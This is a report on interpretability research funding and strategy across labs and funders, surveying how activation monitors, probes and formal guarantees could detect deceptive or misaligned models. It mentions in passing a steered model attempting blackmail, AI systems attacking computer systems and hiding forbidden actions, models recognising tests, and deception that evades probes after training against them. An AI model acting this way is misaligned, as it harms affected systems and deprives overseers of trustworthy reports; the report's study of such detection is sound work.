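The team's recommendation is about what the next researcher should work on, not what the whole field should do. Because researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work, the team expects it to attract more people than its value justifies. Members disagree about how much of this work there should be but agree that some of the field should do it.

They also admit that they find it hard to tell whether complete reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded. Rough numbers for 2025 give their broader claim some support. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the number doing pragmatic work at 30 to 60. Pragmatic researchers therefore made up about 20 to 40 per cent of the field if the true total was close to 150 and the two counts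 use similar definitions, which is far from certain.

The argument for steering the next researcher toward an area weakens as more people move into it. Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction, so a funder in December 2026 shouldn't assume that the 2025 balance still holds.

The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and says that it has a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, though they can check whether they share the team's advantages, which include plenty of computing power and access to the newest models and their training data. The team believes its advice applies without these advantages, and points out that simple methods need less computing power. But an outside group couldn't do some of the team's own projects, such as searching the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour.

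### OpenAI's bet on sparse circuits

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls its project of training sparse models "a very ambitious bet" that researchers will find it easier to train a readable network than to untangle an ordinary one. The models resemble GPT-2, except that each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

OpenAI's researchers wrote a set of simple tasks and, for each one, cut the model down to the smallest part that could still do it. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double. Near the end, an attention head copies the type of the opening mark. This circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest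 of the model, and the model fails at the task when they remove the circuit's few connections.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, so the researchers could get both more capability and simpler circuits. This result matters most for the bet because, if the trend continued, understanding would not have to fall further behind as models grew.

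OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The researchers could only partly explain how a model performs a slightly harder task, working out what type of data a variable holds. Sparse models are also inefficient to train and run. OpenAI suggests either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models or finding more efficient ways to train readable ones. Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that readable models would become efficient enough for use at the frontier, and OpenAI's results don't show otherwise.

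OpenAI also wanted something beyond its existing methods because, although reading a model's written reasoning was immediately useful, it considered relying on it fully a brittle strategy that might break down over time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) bears out this concern, noting that OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The decline strengthens the case for looking inside models, but it doesn't favour sparse circuits over probes, which are available now.

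### What Gao and Nanda's team disagree about

Leo Gao, who wrote OpenAI's announcement with five others, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* a few days after Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction. In the comments, Gao described the post as personal opinion, not necessarily the view of OpenAI's interpretability team. This report therefore attributes the arguments that follow to Gao, and the word "bet" and the stated limits to OpenAI.

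Gao first argues that understanding is like a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and inspect everything it is doing. Without one, programmers add lines that print a few values, run the program again and guess. Each run rules out a few possibilities and may mislead them. With a debugger, they often discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks interpretability would help most when a model's outward behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not it is scheming.

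GPT-6 Astra's poorer work on safety research is one such case, because it could have more than one cause. The argument is weaker where a simple behavioural test is enough. Nanda's team, for example, resolved its shutdown puzzle by reading the model's reasoning and rewording the instructions. The first commenter on Gao's post said that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one for full understanding. Programmers routinely fix large programs that no single person understands, so the comparison with debugging supports better inspection tools more than a complete account.

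Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to hold for future systems. People who fix software by changing settings at random don't know why the fix worked or what will undo it. Gao believes that the users of many pragmatic safety methods are in the same position and are hoping the methods last long enough.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had anticipated part of this. The team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. If they don't, all empirical safety work loses value, including much of mechanistic interpretability. The team would then prefer to study topics that have stayed relevant across many designs, such as how networks pack many concepts into few neurons.

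The disagreement depends on how different future systems will be and on whether knowledge of small networks carries over to them. Gao expects the same patterns to recur at different sizes, so that a fully understood GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an understandable GPT-2. OpenAI's sparse models are a first test of that idea, but only on small models.

One commenter added an argument for ambitious work that neither side had made. If a developer finds a probe that detects deception and trains the model until the probe stops raising alarms, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. The commenter thinks this limits every method that finds a signal and then optimises against it. Deeper understanding might ease that limit, because a developer could find out why the model deceives and correct the cause. But this assumes that the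 explanation stays accurate under training pressure, which nobody has shown.

The same commenter would call an ambitious programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team uses the same ten-year horizon, so that limit alone doesn't rule out ambitious work. The two sides disagree about how to judge along the way whether the work is succeeding. Gao would measure the quality of the explanations, while Nanda's team would measure what people can do with them.

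They disagree less about what the field should do. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of Gao's post, and Nanda's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several. A reader of the post welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind trying complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing. Outside funders can leave one approach to a laboratory only if the laboratory shares its results, including the failures.

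### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei set out Anthropic's position in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and announced that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability. The company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He also described a more distant aim, an "MRI for AI", which would be a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault in an advanced model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use a scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and look again. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years.

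By his own estimates, the scan might come too late. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while the scan would not be ready until 2030 even if it took only five years. He proposed to narrow the gap by putting more researchers on the problem, having governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, and restricting exports of AI chips to China. He hoped the restrictions would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability.

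The technical evidence behind the 2027 goal was encouraging but thin. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found perhaps 3 per cent of them. It had traced only a few circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. Several teams had succeeded in the hidden-fault exercise, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei acknowledged that a gap remained between theory and practical value.

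He had commercial reasons too. Anthropic planned to sell interpretability to customers who need to explain decisions, as mortgage lenders must by law, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. This motive could sustain research that a company would not fund for safety alone. But a lender needs explanations of individual decisions, which would not show that a model has no hidden faults.

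### Exploring first and testing at the end

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes, with Jack Lindsey's help, the approach of his team at Anthropic. The team starts with an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries every available tool, including features, probes and steering, until it understands what is going on. This approach fits neither Gao's programme nor Nanda's. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of concentrating on tasks too early.

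One project began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to correspond to how much the model was behaving as the Assistant. They could then test whether holding the activations at a high value along this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Nanda's team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had begun by looking for a task.

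The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 started in the same way. Someone wondered what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking it was in real use, and the steered model attempted blackmail more often. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without increasing blackmail. A researcher who only wanted to stop those mentions might have settled for one of these vectors.

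Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement about which findings to pursue and partly to early access to new models. Those among the first to examine a new frontier model are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. The team doesn't expect many of its readers to have such access. A foundation that gives an outside group the same freedom to explore, but no access to new models, should expect fewer discoveries for its money.

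### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, a long-term goal. It now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise from training, and it also studies models at levels of description other than individual components.

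The team wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations, partly because black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has less information.

Incidents have also created demand for interpretability research. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision. Nanda had predicted this demand in his 2025 talk. He said that if a model puts a security hole in important monitoring code, the developer needs a rigorous account of what happened, because the model might simply have been confused.

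The move resembles Google DeepMind's, but a funder should not count it as a second independent finding that complete understanding is out of reach. Nanda's team gave disappointment with ambitious work as one of its main reasons, whereas the reasons above are that present models cause problems interpretability researchers can help with now. A laboratory could move staff to urgent investigations even if complete understanding were just as achievable as it looked in 2025. For a foundation, that may be a reason to fund the long-term work that the laboratory has cut back.

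#### Where the 2027 goal stands

The change of priorities is compatible with Anthropic's goal of detecting most problems by 2027, which may not require full understanding. Monitors that read activations are a more direct way to detect them. The deadline is vague, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning of the year or the end.

Anthropic's own documents nevertheless show that detection of misalignment was far from reliable in the second half of 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The evidence is the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic could put much more weight on the assessment if it had a dependable scan for misalignment.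 Among the limitations listed in the report are that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Amodei has meanwhile asked for more time. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a real reversal, because Amodei had thought the 2023 call for a pause premature. Two more years would run to late 2028, and a chief executive who expected to detect most problems on schedule would have less reason to want the extra time.

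The idea of a race has changed as well. In 2025 Amodei wrote that people could steer the progress of AI but not stop it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The deadline for safety results therefore depends partly on developers' decisions. It is less clear how much extra time a pause gives researchers, because a company can keep training models and using them internally, and its competitors may not pause at all.

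### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Goodfire is an interpretability start-up. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports a $50 million round less than a year after the company was founded, led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the other investors. Amodei had mentioned in his essay that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company raised a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg reported that it had raised $209 million in total by then.

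Goodfire's premise is that a science of neural networks will lead to tools for debugging and designing them, much as the microscope led to new methods throughout biology. In September 2026 Ai2, an institute that publishes its models along with the data and methods used to train them, described an example. Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the improvements in general ability. The work relied on Ai2's openness, since tracing behaviour to training examples requires access to them.

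After its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026, OpenAI became interested in buying the interpretability startup Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff investigated the breaches. The headline price is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, passes on a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

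OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, using model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will give outsiders less assurance, because they would need an assessor that reports to them and can publish unwelcome results.

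#### A case for ambitious work from inside a company

Investors' money also pays for research with no obvious product. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that much of the field, himself included, had been wrong to think of networks as tangled. The standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has too few. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder, before they can study it. Cammarata thinks they can study most neurons directly.

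Cammarata's main example is InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to read. He attributes this to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network is given ordinary later design improvements, with no change in its size or training data. One famous neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, which seemed to prove superposition. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape they share.

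If Cammarata is right, the disappointment that swayed Google DeepMind's team came from a method designed to solve the wrong problem, and the case for ambitious work is stronger than it looked in 2025. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its clearest evidence comes from an image network. According to Newsroom America, Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

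Readable neurons would not be enough for assurance. ARC's researchers could describe what groups of neurons do in a network with 432 parameters but still could not calculate how often it fails. Readable neurons also would not remove the difficulties that Nanda's team found with long reasoning and outside tools. The essay's results are a reason to fund attempts to replicate them on language models, preferably by people whose company does not sell interpretability.

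Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible purchase, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### Staff, computing power and money

The laboratories have explained their reasons in much more detail than their spending. Few published figures would help an outsider work out how any laboratory divides its effort between understanding and assurance.

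| Organisation | Figures in its published accounts or the press | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None in the team's account of its change of direction | Size of the team, computing power, budget |
| OpenAI | Six authors on the sparse-circuits announcement | Size of the team, computing power, budget |
| Anthropic | Five people in Lindsey's team in December 2025 | Other interpretability staff, computing power, budget |
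| Goodfire | $209 million raised by February 2026 | Share spent on research, and on which kind |

The figure for Lindsey's team comes from a footnote by Nanda's team, not from Anthropic. Amodei's essay doesn't give the starting size of the effort that Anthropic was doubling, so readers can't check whether it doubled. Goodfire's total is the largest sum of money in the table, but it is what investors paid for a share of the company, and some of it will go on sales, product development and computing for customers.

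Without these figures, a foundation can't tell whether its grant would fill a gap or duplicate work a laboratory already pays for. It can ask the laboratory how many people work on results expected within 18 months, how many work on longer-term research, and whether it will keep the second group after the next incident.

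## How foundations and governments have chosen

Foundations and governments explain their terms in more detail than the laboratories do because they have to tell applicants what they prefer, what a proposal must show, how much they will pay and for how long. A call for proposals is good evidence of what a funder wanted before it read any applications, but weaker evidence of where the money went. The areas a funder likes best may not attract strong applications, and funders change their minds, as the British agency ARIA did partway through a £59 million programme.

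### Open Philanthropy's favourites

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research in AI safety. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) covers 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites, set a high bar for three and left the other ten unmarked. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years.

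Nine of the areas belong to its groups on model transparency and on "trust from first principles".

| Area | Mark | Work the foundation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Using interpretability on realistic tasks, such as steering a model |
| Estimation of rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Estimating the chance of an output too rare to turn up in random tests |
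| Activation monitoring | None | Testing how well probes catch harmful actions |
| Feature representations | None | Finding features, with more variety than sparse autoencoders offer |
| Toy models | None | Building small models that capture a difficulty found in large ones |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Setting standard tasks on which to compare methods |
| Externalised reasoning | None | Training models that depend on reasoning in writing |
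| Theory of inductive biases | None | Explaining why models generalise well or badly |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Designing language models that are easier to interpret |

Open Philanthropy favoured research on applications of interpretability because it knew of few. Interpretability had seldom outperformed black-box methods, and the foundation wanted researchers to try it on useful, realistic tasks.

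Both favourites have a fairly clear test of success. Researchers can see whether a method outperforms its rivals on a task, and they can check an estimate against events common enough to count. Success is harder to judge for a toy model. Speed of payoff alone does not explain the choices. Activation monitoring is closer to everyday use than anything else in the table but is not marked as a favourite, while estimating rare misbehaviour is a favourite even though ARC, which works on that problem, has a method only for untrained networks.

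Most of the other favourites were ways of attacking a model or studying its misbehaviour, but understanding models can help with those too. In latent adversarial training, researchers search for activations, rather than texts, that make a model misbehave, and then train it to behave well even with those activations. The search can turn up activations that no real text would produce. Open Philanthropy suggested that a better description of normal activations, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder, could keep the search realistic. A proposal to study how activations are distributed might therefore look like pure science, even if the results are later used in a safety method.

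The high bar for transparent architectures matters because OpenAI later did this kind of work with its sparse circuits. Open Philanthropy was most interested in a different version, in which models do more of their reasoning in plain language. It wanted applicants to build at least the equivalent of Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. The cost of training new language models may explain the high bar, though the foundation's summary of the area gives no reason.

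#### Trust without understanding

Open Philanthropy explained its "trust from first principles" group by analogy with nuclear power plants and rockets, which engineers trust by relying on tested theories of how the parts behave rather than by building many and seeing which ones fail. The foundation wanted a similar basis for trusting AI and thought that people might not need to understand any particular model in detail. ARC's programme has the same aim.

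Open Philanthropy funded this group mostly with later systems in mind. It expected many current safety techniques to fail once AI systems could outwit their overseers or reliably tell a test from a real opportunity. To trust such systems, people would need a way to predict their behaviour in new situations, and the foundation thought this would take fundamental research.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that such research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, but thought there might still be enough time. Projects of at most two years are poorly suited to research that may take decades to become useful. Open Philanthropy also offered general support for research institutes and start-up money for new academic laboratories, which suit long-term work better. Applicants with two-year projects can't promise the final benefit, so they should explain what new knowledge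 the project will give the next funder.

#### After the call

The marks don't show how much of the $40 million went to each area. Open Philanthropy gave more detail about recipients in an earlier round of grants for work on deep learning. It recommended about $15.7 million in that round and named five academics under interpretability, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Surya Ganguli of Stanford.

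More recently, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, the research behind control evaluations. That is more than the foundation had planned to spend on all 21 areas in 2025. The recommendation shows that interpretability has to compete for assurance funding with methods that may not need to look inside a model, although a single grant doesn't show how the foundation divides its whole portfolio.

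Funders' choices also depend on how many people they have who can judge proposals. Coefficient Giving (2026) was allocating around $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. This shortage favours large grants to familiar organisations, which take less effort per dollar than dozens of small ones. Open Philanthropy had already admitted that its 2025 list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. A foundation that wants to fund unfamiliar basic research may need to hire someone who can assess it before advertising the funding.

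### Schmidt Sciences' two calls

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences ran one call for interpretability tools and another for a broader science of trustworthy AI. The interpretability call, a pilot, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years to develop methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer the models away from it. Schmidt Sciences defined such behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Under that definition a false statement isn't enough to establish deception, because the model might be mistaken, so researchers also need evidence of what the model represents.

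The pilot's main condition is that a tool must outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights. Without this comparison, a team could build a detector and never learn that another model reading the same transcript would have done better. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

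Beating a baseline doesn't by itself provide assurance, since a probe could catch twice as many lies as a black-box monitor and still miss most of them. Requiring a probe to beat the baseline can also exclude one that catches fewer lies overall but catches some that the monitor misses. A funder interested in assurance should therefore also ask how much better the probe and monitor do together than the monitor does alone.

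In its pilot, Schmidt Sciences excluded several kinds of research, such as new training objectives for sparse autoencoders, forecasts of how models will generalise, and general-purpose auditing, unless applicants tested their effect on deceptive behaviour. The pilot therefore mostly funds monitors and corrections for one type of fault. It would not fund an audit method that searches for any hidden fault, even though such a method might contribute more to a safety case.

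Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a stricter test, a competition in which red teams produce models with deceptive behaviours and blue teams try to find them. The blue teams don't know the behaviours in advance, so they can't tune their tools to detect those particular ones. However, deception that a red team plants may differ from deception that arises by accident.

Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants for a wider range of questions in its Science of Trustworthy AI call. One tier offered up to $1 million and the other $1 million to $5 million or more, again for one to three years. For the larger tier, Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals that would pursue a few central questions deeply and could change what the field believes is possible.

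In the agenda for the call, Schmidt Sciences compared the development of advanced AI to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties emerge. Many of the agenda's questions are about understanding, such as why training settles on one solution when many would fit the data, and when a model learns "user approval" in place of "helpfulness". Others are about assurance, such as what evidence would justify relying on a lie detector in a safety case, and how to estimate the probability of failures that never appear in a finite set of tests. Another question is when changing features or circuits works better than ordinary training, which the interpretability pilot could help answer.

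Schmidt Sciences listed common reasons why proposals fail. Some applicants propose a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing or predicts real behaviour. Others write that they "will explore" a topic without naming any experiments or baselines, or don't explain what anyone would learn if the project failed. These requirements are useful for basic research because an applicant can satisfy them with a project that will have no practical use for ten years.

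The larger maximum grant doesn't prove that Schmidt Sciences values understanding more, since neither call gives a total budget. Schmidt Sciences did say it might invest much more in interpretability if the pilot showed signs of meaningful progress. It planned to announce decisions on both calls in the summer of 2026, so even a one-year project would finish in mid-2027 at the earliest. An award from the 2025 round of the trustworthy AI programme indicates the size of the smaller grants. Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study when, why and how language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of reasoning towards a preferred conclusion, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

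### ARIA's programme of guarantees

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds work on formal assurance, not interpretability. Its researchers try to prove what a system will do in a precisely described environment, without having to explain how a neural network inside the system reaches its decisions. The programme is still a useful comparison because ARIA first decided what assurance it wanted and then chose the research to pursue it.

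Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explained why ordinary testing would not be enough. Users can write prompts that no evaluation included, or connect the model to other software in ways nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form:

for every starting condition *C* in a family *I*, P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*

The family *I* can be infinite. For an electricity grid, it might contain every combination of demand and weather within stated limits, and the unsafe outcome might be a blackout. The limit *p* has to hold for each combination, not just on average across a sample.

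He proposed to do this with a "gatekeeper". Advanced AI would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a definition of harm. Another AI system would then learn to do the job in a way that makes its behaviour easy to verify. AI would search for a proof that the system stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, so the search can be very hard as long as the proof is easy to check.

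Dalrymple divided the programme into three parts and matched each to an objection. The scaffolding part was to build tools for writing and checking mathematical definitions of real-world safety, in response to people who think such definitions are impossible. The machine-learning part was to show that a system with a guarantee could outperform one without it. The applications part was to show that organisations would use these systems in areas such as electricity grids, clinical trials and supply chains.

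He also hoped to change how governments and companies saw their options. In his simplified model, they would agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees if the research took less than about 15 years and the restricted systems captured more than about 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value. He estimated that they then expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent.

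#### What ARIA cancelled

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, just before applications closed for that part's main phase. It had set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, for one non-profit organisation to do the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the capabilities ARIA was about to pay for to arrive soon "by default", and thought ARIA would probably not select any team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked about stopping immediately, Dalrymple realised that they could, and the chief executive agreed.

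ARIA later also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that the pace of progress had proved this assumption false. A safer way to release powerful AI has less effect on overall risk if the same abilities are already available without safeguards. ARIA let existing first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few.

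Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The programme now has two parts, tooling and applications, with cybersecurity as the first application. It will end in late 2027.

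The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents that write software and proofs together. They would also handle certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. A Lyapunov function, the classic example, assigns a number to every state of a system, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the number always falls as the system moves, the system must settle down. A neural network can learn a certificate for a system too complicated to analyse by hand.

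By December 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals for cybersecurity software on a rolling basis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints to build components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a separate red team attacks each component. Applicants must state the threats and assumptions that the proof covers.

#### Lessons for interpretability funders

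ARIA cancelled two parts of the programme before they could test mathematical guarantees on a large scale, for reasons that had more to do with the pace of AI progress than with the mathematics. Its changes are therefore not evidence that such guarantees are impossible. Because Dalrymple had set out the assumptions behind his plan, ARIA could name one that had failed and redirect the money. An interpretability funder could do the same by writing down who is supposed to use a result, on which systems, and under what conditions it would matter.

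ARIA expanded the general part, expecting companies to supply the machine learning but not the tools for checking it. Interpretability funders face a similar question, because the next AI agents may label features or run routine experiments cheaply. Research on whether to believe those agents' results is less likely to happen without a grant.

ARIA also narrowed what it was trying to assure. The original plan covered an AI system's actions in the world, whereas the cybersecurity work covers software that an AI helps to produce, so researchers can state precisely what they are trying to prove. If a bank used an AI agent to maintain its payment code, a proof that the code lacked certain kinds of security hole would be valuable even if nobody knew the agent's goals, because the bank could check the code and rely less on the agent. The proof would not cover properties nobody had specified, or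 what the agent does elsewhere. Interpretability is more useful for work that people can't specify and check, such as research or advice.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds research, connects assurance to understanding more directly. Its alignment team drafts sketches of safety cases, looks for steps that nobody can yet support, and turns those gaps into research problems. The team expects it can state many of them as well-defined problems in existing fields. A theorist can then work on a problem without becoming an expert in AI safety, while the funder still knows which part of the safety case the answer would support.

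The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two aims: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. The research areas run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, which covers one of these areas, looks for the factors that shape what a model learns, because a model can score well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere.

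UK AISI's *Interpretability* shows how closely the two goals can depend on each other. One question is whether there are universal lying mechanisms, meaning mechanisms that any powerful AI system would have to use to deceive people. If they exist, a detector built on them has a good chance of working on future models; otherwise, developers may have to validate a new detector for each model. This is a basic question about how networks work, and a safety case that relies on a lie detector depends on the answer.

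The institute also asks whether detectors become less effective when developers train models against them, and whether a probe meant to detect a model's beliefs might instead track what the model thinks a user believes. For later systems, it suggests testing sparse autoencoders on superhuman chess programs, which may use concepts that people lack. If the features don't help there, researchers will have a warning well before they need to interpret a superhuman general-purpose system.

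Demand far exceeded the money available. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen. Total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, an average of about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million.

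The announcement gives no breakdown by area, so readers can't work out how much went to interpretability. It describes three projects as examples of the range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses in ordinary language and another checks them. A group of economists is studying incentives for AI systems and what those systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope to predict which of many possible solutions a model will learn, which could add a good deal to scientific understanding even if it never leads to a safety guarantee.

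The Alignment Project's terms are stricter than a typical foundation's. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the institute pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. This protects public money, but it suits universities better than small groups without savings, and work with predictable steps better than exploratory work. UK AISI's *Grants* describes similar terms for the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 and asks for research that would not otherwise happen.

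Continuity is a bigger problem for long-term research, because a team that needs five years to understand how models learn can't rely on a fund that may run only once. When the government announced the awards in February 2026, it expected a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

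### Public funding in the United States

American agencies were funding research on explaining AI decisions before the current generation of language models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built systems that gave reasons for their outputs and studied whether those reasons helped people decide when to rely on the systems. An explanation can help a user without accurately describing the system's computation, so the programme could succeed without producing what a safety case would need today.

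The National Science Foundation funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, a $9 million project led by David Bau at Northeastern University. It runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers inspect and change the activations remotely, so a university team can study a model too large for its own machines. The service supports both scientific understanding and safety assurance, but it can't give outsiders access to the internals of a model that a company keeps private.

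In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan stated priorities, and agencies still needed money from Congress to act on them.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes a more detailed proposal in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It recommends that the government make interpretability a strategic priority in its national research plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, DARPA and the National Science Foundation could include interpretability in their budget requests, and Congress would decide how much to provide. The proposal suggests grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, but it doesn't propose a total sum.

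The memorandum understates how much the choice among these instruments matters. The government can give a grant for an open question, but it can't promise to buy an interpretability tool without specifying what it must do. Advance commitments are therefore a poor fit for basic research but suit monitors, because a buyer can require a certain detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms.

FAS also recommends agreements under which agencies would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes use, and interpretability researchers would help fix the weaknesses the agencies find. This would give researchers real faults to work on, including some that only national security staff would think to look for.

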